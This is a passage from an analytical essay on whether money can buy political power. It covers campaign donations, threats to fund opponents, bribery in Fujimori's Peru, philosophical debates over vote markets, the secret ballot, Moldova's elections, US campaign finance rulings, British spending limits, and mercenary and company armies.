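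This helps to explain why donations look so small beside government budgets. It explains less about sugar, where the figures measure what the producers themselves gained. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) reports that the sugar programme gave producers a net gain of more than $1 billion in 1998, while the industry's political committees gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

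If Tullock was right, there should be more rent seeking where rulers don't have to hide their favours. Hillman and Ursprung cite studies of African autocracies and communist states that fit this prediction. They concede that direct measurements are scarce, because governments that profit from granting favours have no reason to publish the figures.

### Payments that the records miss

Campaign records don't show every benefit a donor can provide. A company can hire an official's relative, give to his favourite charity or offer him a job when he retires. A rich person can also persuade friends to donate, or pay for advertising through a nonprofit group that doesn't have to name its donors.

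Battaglini and colleagues studied the deaths of 278 donors who had ranked among the 1,000 largest in an election cycle from 2008 to 2018. After a donor died, the House candidates that donor had supported became about 2.8 percentage points less likely to win later elections, and the effect was larger in close races. The size of the donor's own gifts did not explain the loss. Donations from other people and spending by outside groups changed as well.

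The death of a donor who lived in the same state or had similar economic interests, but had never given to the candidate, had no significant effect. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a recorded gift is often a sign of a relationship that brings much more help than the gift. If donors gave only for personal satisfaction, or had influence only through threats, a donor's death should not have hurt the candidate much.

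Their evidence about legislation is weaker. While a top donor was alive, about half of the legislators he supported sponsored bills with provisions relevant to one of his companies. After his death, about three-quarters of those legislators stopped sponsoring such bills. But legislators stop working on a subject for many reasons, so this change alone does not show how many had been acting for the donor.

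Hidden help would have to be very large to explain the low recorded spending by itself. In Tullock's lottery, two contenders for a $1 billion prize each spend $250 million. To match that, the sugar industry would have needed to provide about ninety times its recorded donations in other forms.

### Offers that cost almost nothing

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that a buyer might win a vote by promising large sums they would almost never have to pay. Suppose a developer wants a nine-member council to approve a building that each member would pay $10,000 to stop. The developer privately offers each councillor $11,000 for a yes vote that decides the result and $1 for a yes vote that doesn't.

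Each councillor then does better by voting yes. If her vote is decisive, $11,000 more than makes up for a building she dislikes. If it isn't, her vote can't change the outcome, so she may as well take the dollar. All nine vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the building for $9.

The trick works only if the councillors believe that the developer will pay, the developer can see how they voted, and the councillors don't agree among themselves to vote no. They must also care only about the result of the vote. If residents would blame councillors for voting yes, and each councillor valued the damage to her career at $5,000, the developer would have to pay each one at least that much. Most legislators have to explain their votes, so the trick probably explains little of the missing money, but it does show that a small payment doesn't prove small influence.

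### The threat to fund an opponent

Chamon and Kaplan argue that interest groups get much of their influence from money they never spend. In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and tells her it will give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support it. If she refused, she would lose the $2,000 and her opponent would gain $10,000, so the offer affects her about as much as a $12,000 donation would. The weaker candidate gets nothing, but he also has a reason to support the group, because if he does, it gives his opponent only $2,000 instead of $10,000.

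In very close races, the group may not have to pay anyone. An earlier version of the theory, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), compares the candidates' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if neither supported the group, but each fears that the other will, so both support it for free.

The theory predicts that groups seeking a narrow favour will give to only one candidate in a race, and mostly to those who are sure to win. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990, but a company that only wants access would do the same. The threats were also modest in those years, because the law limited how much a committee could give a candidate. A donation at that limit wins a House challenger very few votes, so many groups would have had to make the same threat before an incumbent had much to fear.

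Super PACs removed that limit in practice. Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best recent case for the threat theory. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and she lost the primary. Later that year Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate's banking committee and was sceptical of the industry. Soon after the election the group announced that it already had more than $100 million for 2026.

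In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The industry had wanted such a law, and 18 Democratic senators and about a hundred House Democrats voted for it. Some of them may have feared losing their seats as Sherrod Brown had. But Donald Trump also backed the bill, and some Democrats preferred new rules to none. Fairshake's threat could work as long as politicians believed in it, even though the group may not have caused the defeats that made them afraid. Porter was already behind, and Ohio voted for Trump by a wide margin.

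Retiring legislators offer a good test because nobody can threaten their re-election. If the theory is right, Democrats facing a close race should have moved towards the industry more than similar colleagues who were leaving Congress. The Democrats in close races should also have started moving when Fairshake showed its strength, rather than when Trump won or when opinion in their party changed. Messages in which legislators or their staff discussed the group's money would be even stronger evidence.

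Threats are weaker when someone else offers to protect the target. When an AI-industry super PAC attacked Alex Bores in 2026, a rival network spent nearly twice as much in his favour. He still lost, but a legislator who can expect that much help has less reason to give in beforehand.

### What Vladimiro Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief, ran much of the government in the 1990s in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, legislators and the media. Bribes normally leave no records, but Montesinos made many of the recipients sign for the money and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to work out what each kind of support cost between 1998 and 2000.

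| Who took the bribes | Usual monthly bribe | Approximate monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | less than $300,000 |
| Owners of large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | more than $3 million |

The total for judges is a rough estimate, because many of the payments are unknown.

Montesinos could buy legislators cheaply because he had many to choose from. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. The other 69 members were in the opposition, and if one asked for too much, Montesinos could try another. He paid twelve to change sides and five others to stay in their parties and inform on them.

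He could not replace a television channel in the same way. Silencing four of the five private broadcasters would have achieved little if the fifth showed the public what he was doing. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large payment, no matter how many others he had already paid. Television owners were also richer than judges, although many of their companies were deep in debt.

McMillan and Zoido think television mattered most partly because people are more willing to protest when they know that others have seen the same evidence. Most Peruvians got their news from television, and newspapers reached far fewer of them. Montesinos paid the director of *Expreso*, a mainstream newspaper, $1 million, but he didn't bribe *El Comercio* or *La República*, whose print runs he dismissed as too small to worry about.

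Montesinos also found ways to enforce bargains that no court would uphold. He paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise lost the next payment. The films would have ruined the people in them if he lost power. His contract with one channel required it to let him review every news programme before broadcast. The channel also had to give him a letter of credit each month, which he would destroy once the channel had done as he wished.

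A private buyer would probably have had to pay much more than Montesinos, who had public money to spend, could arrange favourable court rulings and controlled military promotions. By 1997, 73 percent of judges were in provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. When Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports critical of the regime, the government took away his citizenship and a judge handed control of the channel to minority shareholders. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe.

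The bribes did not save the regime. Montesinos's bookkeeper stole a film that showed Montesinos giving a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and opposition politicians obtained it in September 2000. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had never bribed, showed it repeatedly. The larger channels then broadcast it too, and Fujimori soon fled to Japan. The weak economy and his recent win in a widely distrusted election also contributed to his fall.

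### Is influence cheap, or is little of it for sale?

The amount spent on politics can't show whether spending is low because money has low returns or because companies free ride on each other. If returns are low, two companies competing for a $100 million licence would spend $250,000 each. If companies free ride, two industries of 100 companies competing for a rule of the same value would also spend $250,000 per industry.

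The two explanations differ greatly in what they imply a rich newcomer could achieve. Suppose a billionaire takes over one of the industries and would collect the whole $100 million. If companies spend little because they leave the work to one another, the companies on the other side would still do so, and by Hillman and Ursprung's formula he would spend about $1 million and win 99 times in 100. If they spend little because returns are low, a company that spent $1 million against its rival's $250,000 would raise its chance of winning only from 50 percent to 50.3 percent.

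The American evidence fits the low-return case better wherever voters pay attention. Donations have little detectable effect on recorded votes in Congress, and Musk's money did not save Ken Paxton in Texas. The free-riding case is more plausible for obscure favours, since few people have enough at stake to oppose them. Researchers know least about these favours because officials often grant them without a recorded vote.

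Even where influence is cheap now, today's prices are a poor guide to what a very large buyer would pay. Opponents who expected such a buyer would have more reason to organise, and officials would ask for more once they knew how much he could afford. Some people would refuse to sell at any price. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the family behind Channel N and the newspaper *El Comercio*, which it had controlled since 1898, may have valued its reputation too highly for Montesinos to bribe it.

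## What is money forbidden to buy, and do the bans hold?

Most countries ban the sale of votes and verdicts, but such bans work unevenly. Hardly anyone in a rich democracy can now buy a judgeship or a regiment, and the secret ballot makes buying votes unreliable because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. The law does much less to keep private money out of election campaigns, especially in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down a series of restrictions since 1976.

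### Walzer's blocked exchanges

Michael Walzer made the best-known philosophical case for such bans in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). In the chapter *Money and Commodities*, he asks what money can buy before he asks how a society should distribute it, because wealth matters less when it can buy fewer things.

Walzer thinks a good should be distributed according to what it means to the people who share it. If they think medical care is for the sick, then who gets it should depend on who is ill. Who gets a yacht can properly depend on money, but who wins a lawsuit should not. Walzer uses the term "complex equality" for a society that keeps these spheres apart. According to the New York Review of Books, the idea is attractive because it matters much less that some people own yachts if nobody can turn a fortune into control of politics.

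Walzer lists fourteen kinds of blocked exchange, which *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, sets out with page numbers. Several concern power. Citizens may not sell their votes, and officials may not sell their decisions. Nobody may buy a political office, a verdict in a criminal trial, or an exemption from military service or jury duty. Walzer objects when money gives its owner control over people as well as goods, but not when a shopkeeper makes a good profit.

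Societies have not always blocked these exchanges. During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to stay at home. Anger about the fee contributed to the New York draft riots of 1863, and Congress abolished it for most men the next year. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, regrets that military service has since become a private decision instead of a shared duty. Rich Americans no longer need to buy an exemption, so the ban on selling one has no practical effect.

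Separate spheres may not produce much equality. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, pointed out that the same people could come first in every sphere without buying anything. For example, the qualities that make someone rich might also make her persuasive in politics. Walzer replied that if this happened, a society of equals would not be a real possibility, which concedes a good deal. Arneson's objection also fits the evidence from Germany and the Netherlands, where policy follows the views of better-off people although private donations matter less.

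In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods. He says we should not sort goods mainly by whether people may buy and sell them, and should re-examine what goods mean instead of taking their meanings as given. He also offers a different explanation of why some sales are wrong. His objection has some historical support, because two of Europe's strongest states openly sold positions of power for centuries.

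### When judgeships and regiments had a price

French kings sold public offices to raise money. In *Venality* (1996), the historian William Doyle estimates that about 70,000 posts were for sale by 1789, including most judgeships. From 1604, an officeholder who paid the crown a yearly tax of one-sixtieth of the post's value could sell the post or leave it to his son.

Buying a judgeship in France brought political power. The highest courts, the *parlements*, had to register royal laws before they took effect, and in the eighteenth century they repeatedly held up new taxes. To lawfully remove a troublesome judge, the king had to refund the price of the office, which he could seldom afford. A French judge therefore owned a share of public authority as property, which no modern donor does.

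The French monarchy had considered reform but could not afford to buy back the offices it had sold. The revolutionaries abolished the sale of offices in August 1789, along with feudal privileges, and declared that careers should be open to talent. They compensated the owners in a paper currency that soon lost most of its value.

The British army sold commissions in the infantry and cavalry until 1871. In the mid-nineteenth century the official price of a lieutenant-colonelcy in an ordinary infantry regiment was £4,500, and buyers often paid far more. The Earl of Cardigan, who later led the Charge of the Light Brigade, reportedly paid about £40,000 for command of a cavalry regiment. Supporters argued that officers who owned property would never do what Cromwell's army had done and help a general overthrow the government.

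A commission gave its buyer authority over several hundred armed men, but only within a chain of command. Cardigan could flog a soldier or ruin a junior officer's career, but he couldn't march the regiment against his neighbours, because the soldiers served the Crown, which could dismiss him.

Failures in the Crimean War and the victories of Prussia's professionally trained officers discredited the system. When the House of Lords delayed a bill to abolish it, William Gladstone's government had Queen Victoria cancel the warrant that permitted the sales. The Lords then passed the bill, because it included compensation for the officers.

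France and Britain accepted these sales for so long that appealing to the shared meaning of an office would not have settled the matter. Some people in both countries always thought the sales were wrong, and Walzer could say that their view was part of the shared meaning too. But governments acted only when they had another way to fill the posts and were willing to compensate the owners. Both bans have lasted. Appointments are public, so it is hard to hide who holds an office, though it can still be hard to prove why they got it.

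### Should people be free to sell their votes?

A few philosophers would lift the ban on selling votes. Freiman (2014), in *Vote Markets*, argues that a sale normally benefits both sides. If a citizen who doesn't care who wins would rather have $30 than her vote, and another citizen would willingly pay that for it, both gain from the trade.

But other people may lose. Freiman discusses an example by the economist Greg Mankiw in which three voters decide on a project that costs $9, paid for by a $3 tax on each of them. The project is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to Ben and Carl. They vote it down, which is sensible because it costs more than it is worth. But if Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote, the project passes. Andy and Ben each end up $1 better off and Carl $3 worse off, so the group loses $1.

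Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, replied that this objection would also count against ordinary persuasion, and Freiman agrees. Carl would lose the same $3 if Andy talked Ben into voting yes without paying him, and nobody would ban that. The reply is only partly convincing. To persuade Ben, Andy has to find something good about the project, but a $4 payment would work even if the project were terrible.

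Freiman also argues that a market in votes would reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 50.01 percent of voters slightly prefer one candidate, and the other 49.99 percent dread him so much that they would emigrate if he won. In an ordinary election he wins. If votes were for sale, the minority could buy enough to stop him, and the people who sold would hardly mind.

But how much someone will pay for a vote depends on her wealth as well as how strongly she feels. Freiman answers that votes would be too cheap for poor people to find the offers irresistible, and that the state could cap prices and spending. He cites a race for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, where two candidates bid $20 to $40 per vote. The margin was 31 votes out of about 11,000.

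Low prices may protect sellers from temptation, but they make it easier for one rich buyer to buy thousands of votes. A strict cap on purchases would prevent that, but it would also stop the passionate minority from buying the votes it needs. In *Against Vote Markets*, Archer and Wilson (2014) also reject Freiman's defence, including his answer to the worry about equality.

Satz objects to vote markets even if buyers and sellers are equally rich and well informed, and every sale leaves both happier. The market would still undermine the rule of one person, one vote, and she thinks voters don't fully own their votes as individuals. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* adds that legalising the trade could be wrong even if some sellers, such as poor people who need the money for food, do nothing wrong.

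Cato Unbound's *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* states the general principle that Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend in *Markets without Limits*. They would still ban the sale of slaves and nuclear weapons, because nobody may have them at all. The principle also rules out some political sales. A juror may not acquit a defendant as a favour to a friend, so she may not do it for $500 either. The same is true of a councillor who awards a contract. But the law lets an ordinary voter choose a candidate to please her husband or on the toss of a coin, so the principle does not rule out selling her vote.

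The disagreement is mostly about what a vote is for. If elections only add up what people want, it is hard to say why a voter shouldn't trade her share. But if voters are supposed to judge what would be good for everyone, a payment gives them a reason not to. Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, calls this kind of objection an argument from corruption and distinguishes it from the worry that poverty forces people to sell. Better wages would answer only the worry about poverty. Sandel also warns that a legal ban may be unwise even when a sale is wrong, since bans have drawbacks too.

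### Why the secret ballot spoils the bargain

A working market in votes would need more than legalisation. Buyers would also have to know that sellers voted as promised, and Freiman accepts that contracts to sell votes would be unenforceable under a secret ballot.

British voters declared their choice in public until 1872. In the United States, parties printed their own ballots, often in recognisable colours, until the states began to introduce official secret ballots in 1888. A party agent could therefore watch a man vote and then pay him.

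Suppose a candidate pays $40 each to 1,000 people who would otherwise have supported his opponent. If he can watch them vote, each vote costs him $40. If the ballot is secret and only 100 of them vote as agreed, each vote costs him $400. Television advertising is legal and appears to cost less, at $125 to $365 per vote.

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. In *Land and Power* (2008), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that before the reform, right-wing parties did much better in places where many people lived and worked on large estates, because landowners could control how their tenants voted. The secret ballot ended this control, and the difference between these places and others disappeared.

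Vote buyers also adapted. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser searched late nineteenth-century New York newspapers and found that reports of parties paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home became more common after the state adopted the secret ballot. Party agents could still easily check whether a farmer had turned up, even though they couldn't see how he voted.

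Postal voting weakens the protection that the secret ballot gives against vote buying, because a buyer can watch the seller fill in the ballot. Candidates in Dodge County bid for absentee ballots. Phones weaken the protection too, since a voter can photograph her ballot to prove how she voted. Italy has banned phones from polling booths since 2008.

### What handouts achieve

In many poorer democracies, parties still give voters cash, food or building materials before elections. In *Perverse Accountability* (2005), Susan Stokes used surveys from Argentina to argue that this can work despite the secret ballot, because local party workers know their neighbours well enough to guess how they voted. Someone who takes a bag of food and then avoids the party's organiser may get nothing next time. Repeated dealings make up for the lack of a contract, as monthly bribes did in Peru.

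Simeon Nichter's *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (2008) used the same Argentine data and offered a simpler explanation. He thought that parties mostly rewarded their own supporters for going to the polls. A party would then need to know only that these people voted, not how they voted. This would give parties less power than vote buying, because paying for turnout can mobilise existing supporters but can't turn opponents into supporters.

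Electoral handouts may not buy votes. In *Do Electoral Handouts Affect Voting Behavior?* (2018), Jenny Guardado and Leonard Wantchekon used surveys from several African countries and found that receiving a gift made little difference to whether people voted or whom they chose. If several parties give gifts in the same village, voters can accept them all and then vote as they like.

Parties do not choose recipients at random, so survey comparisons can mislead. *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014) reports an experiment by Pedro Vicente in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which a campaign urged people in randomly chosen areas not to let gifts influence their vote. Turnout fell in those areas and the incumbent did better, which suggests that gifts had been bringing out voters for his challenger. This is stronger evidence than a survey, but it comes from a small country with unusually widespread vote buying.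 Together, these studies suggest that handouts sometimes affect who votes, and that their effect on people's choices is small or hard to detect.

### Moldova, 2024 and 2025

The largest recent test took place in Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine. In October 2024 Moldovans voted in a presidential election and a referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to the constitution. Ilan Shor, a businessman whom a Moldovan court had convicted over the theft of about $1 billion from the country's banks, was living in Moscow at the time. Moldovan police said his network had sent about $39 million from Russia to more than 138,000 people in September and October. Shor denied wrongdoing.

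By the police figures, each person received about $280 on average. The pro-EU side won the referendum by 10,564 votes out of nearly 1.5 million, so it would have lost if about 5,300 of its supporters had switched sides. President Maia Sandu, who supported joining, won a second term in a runoff two weeks later.

Nobody knows how many votes the money changed, and many recipients probably opposed the European Union already. If one in ten recipients voted no because of the payment, the money moved 13,800 votes at about $2,800 each, a very high price by the standards of American political advertising. But the buyer may not have cared about the price, because the vote was close enough to swing and the payments were tiny compared with the value to Russia of keeping Moldova out of the Union.

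Shor's network also had a partial way around the secret ballot. He reportedly offered organisers a bonus if their polling station voted no. Individual votes are secret, but the authorities publish each station's total, so a buyer can reward a group for its result.

Moldova responded with raids, prosecutions and fines for people who took money. In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, the leader of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling Russian money to Shor's party. She had been almost unknown when she won office in 2023 with Shor's support. Before the September 2025 parliamentary election, the authorities excluded parties they accused of taking illegal money. An undercover BBC reporter found a network offering people about $170 a month to post pro-Russian material online, which a buyer can check much more easily than votes.

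Sandu's party won 55 of the 101 seats. The country's defences probably helped, though many Moldovans also had strong views about Russia that payments of this size would not change. Excluding parties just before a vote is also risky, because a less honest government could use the same power against rivals who had taken no money.

### Musk's payments to people who signed a petition

American federal law makes it a crime to pay people to vote or to register. In October 2024 Elon Musk's America PAC offered money to people who signed a petition supporting the constitutional rights to free speech and to bear arms. Signers had to be registered voters in seven closely contested states. The group paid people $47 for each signer they recruited, and later paid $100 to each signer in Pennsylvania. It also gave $1 million a day to one of the signers.

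Signers could still vote for Kamala Harris or not vote at all, so the group did not pay for votes. But unregistered Pennsylvanians had to register to vote to get the $100. The Justice Department warned the group that the prizes might be illegal, and Philadelphia's district attorney sued, arguing that they were an unlawful lottery. Musk's side replied that it had chosen the winners in advance as suitable spokespeople, not drawn them at random. The day before the election, a judge let the payments continue.

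The petition gave America PAC the names and contact details of likely supporters. Nobody has measured how many of them registered or voted because of the money. Musk repeated the offer in Wisconsin's 2025 judicial race.

The payments were close to the banned purchase but did not clearly fall under the ban. Few private people could cover the cost of trying this or bear the legal risk. A court that rules the day before an election can do little about money already paid.

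### What American donors may still not do

Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, American law has treated limits on campaign spending differently from limits on contributions to candidates. The Supreme Court reasoned that a spending limit reduces how much a person can say, while a contribution limit restricts speech much less and helps prevent corruption. Later cases kept that distinction but removed more of the limits.

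| Ruling | What the Court struck down | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| *Buckley* (1976) | Limits on spending by candidates and independent groups | Limits on gifts to candidates |
| *Citizens United* (2010) | The ban on independent election spending by companies and unions | The ban on company gifts to candidates |
| *McCutcheon* (2014) | The limit on a donor's total gifts to all candidates and parties | The limit on gifts to each one |
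| *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) | Limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates | Limits on gifts, and rules against coordination by outside groups |

A few months after *Citizens United*, a lower court applied its reasoning to groups that spend independently, which created super PACs. Before *McCutcheon*, one donor could give federal candidates, parties and committees a total of $123,200 over two years. Afterwards, a donor could give more than $3 million by giving the maximum to every candidate and committee of one party.

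Until the Court decided *NRSC v. FEC* on 30 June 2026, a party could spend only $65,300 in coordination with most of its House nominees (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, *NRSC v. FEC*). It may now spend any amount, even if it plans every advertisement with the candidate.

In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld limits on coordinated party expenditures, partly because donors might gain "undue influence" over a politician's judgment. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now accepts only one purpose for such laws, which is to prevent an exchange of money for official action or the appearance of such an exchange. American law therefore forbids a donor to buy a decision, but the government may not limit donations merely because they bring influence.

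The 2001 ruling also rested on a worry that donors would use parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. Over two years, a donor may give a candidate $7,000 ($3,500 each for the primary and the general election) but may give a national party committee $88,600 ($44,300 a year). The Court thought two other rules would deal with the problem. A gift that the donor directs to a particular candidate counts towards the limit on gifts to that candidate, and parties and candidates must publish their donations.

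These rules are easier to enforce against an explicit instruction than against an unspoken understanding. A donor who gives to the party at a candidate's fundraising event doesn't need to say whom he hopes to help. Hong and colleagues expect more of these joint events and more scrutiny of whether parties are passing money on for donors.

The ruling will probably matter more to millionaires than to billionaires. About 2,400 people would each have to give one party committee the maximum for two years to match the estimated $212 million that Musk gave to support Ken Paxton. Super PACs can accept unlimited amounts, so he could give them that much alone. Companies can also give to super PACs, but not to national parties.

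Two other bans remain in force. Foreigners who are not permanent residents may not donate to American candidates or spend money on their elections, and nobody may donate in another person's name. In 2024 a judge sentenced Ryan Salame, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to seven and a half years in prison, partly for donating in his own name millions of dollars that came from the FTX founder's businesses. Investigators found the evidence after FTX collapsed and its records became available. It is much harder to tell whose money a nonprofit group is spending when the group doesn't have to name its donors.

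### When is a gift a bribe?

The Supreme Court has also narrowed federal bribery law. Bob McDonnell, then governor of Virginia, and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from Jonnie Williams, who wanted the state's universities to study his company's food supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for Williams and hosted an event at the governor's mansion. A jury convicted McDonnell of corruption, but the Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2016.

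The Court held that a bribe must be for an "official act", meaning a decision or action on a specific matter before the government, or pressure on another official to take one. Setting up a meeting or making a phone call alone is not enough. The judges feared that otherwise prosecutors could charge any politician who took a donation and then helped the donor get a hearing. The ruling places the sale of access largely outside federal bribery law, though an official who sells it may still break ethics rules or state law.

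In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the main federal law against bribing state and local officials covers payments agreed on before the official acts, but not rewards given afterwards without a prior agreement. James Snyder was the mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought garbage trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The dealer later paid him $13,000, which Snyder said was for consulting. Other laws still forbid after-the-fact rewards to federal officials, and states and cities can ban them too.

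An official who hopes for a reward has no contract and, if the reward is lawful, no promise. A dealer who pays once may never pay again, but a company known for rewarding helpful officials doesn't need to promise anything, because officials can see how it treated the last one. *Snyder* therefore helps repeat buyers more than newcomers, unless the newcomer is so rich that officials expect generosity anyway.

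These rulings don't show that officials now sell more decisions. Few people observe such deals, and a fall in convictions could result from either less corruption or weaker law.

### Britain's limits on spending

Britain has restricted candidates' spending since 1883. Their declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in the 1880 general election to about £1 million in 1885, although the number of voters had grown by more than half. In the 2024 election, a candidate could spend roughly £20,000 in the last weeks of the campaign. A party that contested every seat outside Northern Ireland could spend about £34 million over the final year, and a group independent of the parties could spend less than £1 million. Political groups can't buy television or radio advertisements. Rick Jackson spent about five times the British party limit on his campaign for governor of Georgia.

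Alexander Fouirnaies studied these limits in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2021), using records of more than 70,000 candidates from 1885 to 2019. Parliament sometimes changed the limit in some constituencies but not in others, so he could compare them. Where the limit rose, candidates spent more, fewer people stood, races became less competitive, incumbents gained and Labour candidates lost ground. Eric Avis and colleagues similarly found in *Money and Politics* (2022), a study of mayoral elections in Brazil, that stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy and paid for less of their own campaigns. Schools and health services didn't noticeably improve in the short run.

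This is better evidence than a simple comparison of Britain with America, which differ in many other ways. It also agrees with Harvey's results for the American states that lost their limits in 1976. Spending limits seem to reduce how much wealth can influence an election.

Spending limits don't remove rich donors from politics. British law has long let parties accept gifts of any size from registered voters and British companies, and in 2025 Christopher Harborne, a businessman based in Thailand, gave £9 million to Reform UK. That was more than a quarter of what a party could spend in the 2024 campaign. A low limit can make one large donor more important, because he can supply a large share of what the party is allowed to spend. But it also lets a party with enough smaller donors reach the limit without him.

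Some donors also get a seat in the House of Lords. Selling honours has been a crime since 1925, after David Lloyd George's government sold them almost openly, but courts have convicted only one person under the law. In *Is There a Market for Peerages?* (2015), Andrew Mell, Simon Radford and Seth Thévoz found that large party donors received far more nominations to the Lords than chance would explain. But many of these donors were also active party members, whom leaders might have chosen anyway. Without a stated price, prosecutors and researchers can't easily tell a sale from a reward for loyalty. A donor also can't be sure of getting a seat, which carries one vote among several hundred in a chamber that can delay most laws but not block them.

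A ban works best when it leaves the buyer no lawful way to get nearly the same thing. Nothing legal resembles owning a judgeship, and few rich people now try to buy one. A donor who can't hand a senator $1 million can pay a super PAC to advertise for her, and he loses only the certainty that she knows what he expects. Britain's limits prevent much of this kind of spending. In the final year of a general election campaign, a British billionaire could not lawfully spend as much as Musk spent in Texas, but he could buy a national newspaper and use it to support the party he preferred.

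## Can a private buyer purchase armed force?

A rich person can easily hire guards and small units of former soldiers. The best-known combat contracts of the 1990s each cost far less than Elon Musk spent on one Senate race in Texas. Until the nineteenth century, a private company could lawfully raise an army and conquer territory. Today governments are nearly the only buyers of combat services, and most private people who have hired soldiers to overthrow a government have failed.

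### Italian captains for hire

Between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, most Italian city-states stopped relying on their own citizens to fight and hired mercenaries instead. A mercenary captain signed a contract, usually for two to six months, to supply a set number of men and horses. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) describes a 1363 contract in which two captains agreed to raise 1,000 horsemen for Florence. The captains received 150 florins a month, and ordinary mercenaries earned between 6 and 15. John Hawkwood's White Company, one of the largest mercenary companies, could field 10,000 men.

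City officials inspected the troops every week or two, so they could check that the men and horses existed. They could do much less about a company that robbed the countryside or changed sides, because they had no other force strong enough to punish it.

Leeson and Piano argue that rulers accepted the risk of hiring mercenaries because they feared their own citizens more. A mercenary might steal from a ruler, but a foreigner who planned to leave in six months had little reason to replace him. Armed citizens did have a reason, and in 1250 Florence's militia overthrew the city's rulers.

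One model compares a ruler's choices of army by multiplying his chance of staying in power by the share of his wealth he would keep. Suppose half the citizens oppose him and mercenaries would steal a fifth of his wealth. With a citizen army, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping everything, which is worth 0.5 of his wealth on average. With mercenaries, he is sure to keep 0.8 of it, so he hires them. If only a tenth of the citizens oppose him, a citizen army is worth 0.9, so he chooses that instead.

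As the model predicts, stable Venice kept its citizen army while unstable Florence hired mercenaries. But these are only two cities, and some mercenary captains did want to rule. Francesco Sforza, whom Milan had hired to fight Venice, became Milan's duke in 1450. He was Italian and had married the previous duke's daughter, so he had more of a stake in the city than most hired soldiers.

### A company with a quarter of a million soldiers

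The buyers in Italy were mostly governments, but the English East India Company belonged to private shareholders. By 1805 its army was larger than the British Army. It eventually had more than 250,000 men, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces how its powers grew. In 1661 the Crown allowed it to raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765, after the Company had conquered Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and an annual income of five to six million pounds.

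The Company had used its money to build an armed force, and taxes from the land it conquered paid for the next campaign. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, explain why governments allowed this. European states in the seventeenth century could not afford to send armies across oceans or supervise them from months away. A company could raise long-term capital from investors and, with its own ships and soldiers, did not have to pay others for protection. The Dutch East India Company had similar powers and took several strongholds from the Portuguese crown.

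Ruling millions of people and fighting other powers eventually cost the Dutch and English East India Companies more than they earned from trade and taxes. The Dutch company was bankrupt by 1800, and the English company asked for a £1.5 million rescue in the early 1770s. Parliament resolved in 1773 that the English company's military and civil powers belonged to the state, and in 1784 it put the company's government of India under a board of commissioners.

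The Company's directors protested that these were their own rights, but they did not resist by force. Their soldiers were in India, while they and much of the shareholders' property were in London, where Parliament could act against them. They also did not fully control the army. In 1809 more than 90 percent of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied against its governor. A much larger rebellion began among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857, after which the British government took over the administration of India.

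By the late nineteenth century, states could govern distant colonies themselves. Several European governments still chartered new companies to rule parts of Africa and the Pacific, but Phillips and Sharman report that these companies either collapsed within a few years or kept losing money.

### How governments closed the market

The political scientist Janice Thomson argues in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) that states did not become the only legitimate source of international violence until about 1900, according to a summary in The Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005). Rulers had profited from pirates and armed companies, but they could not control whom these groups attacked, and a private raid could draw a country into a war it didn't want. The United States passed its Neutrality Act in 1794, after a French envoy recruited Americans to attack British and Spanish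 targets.

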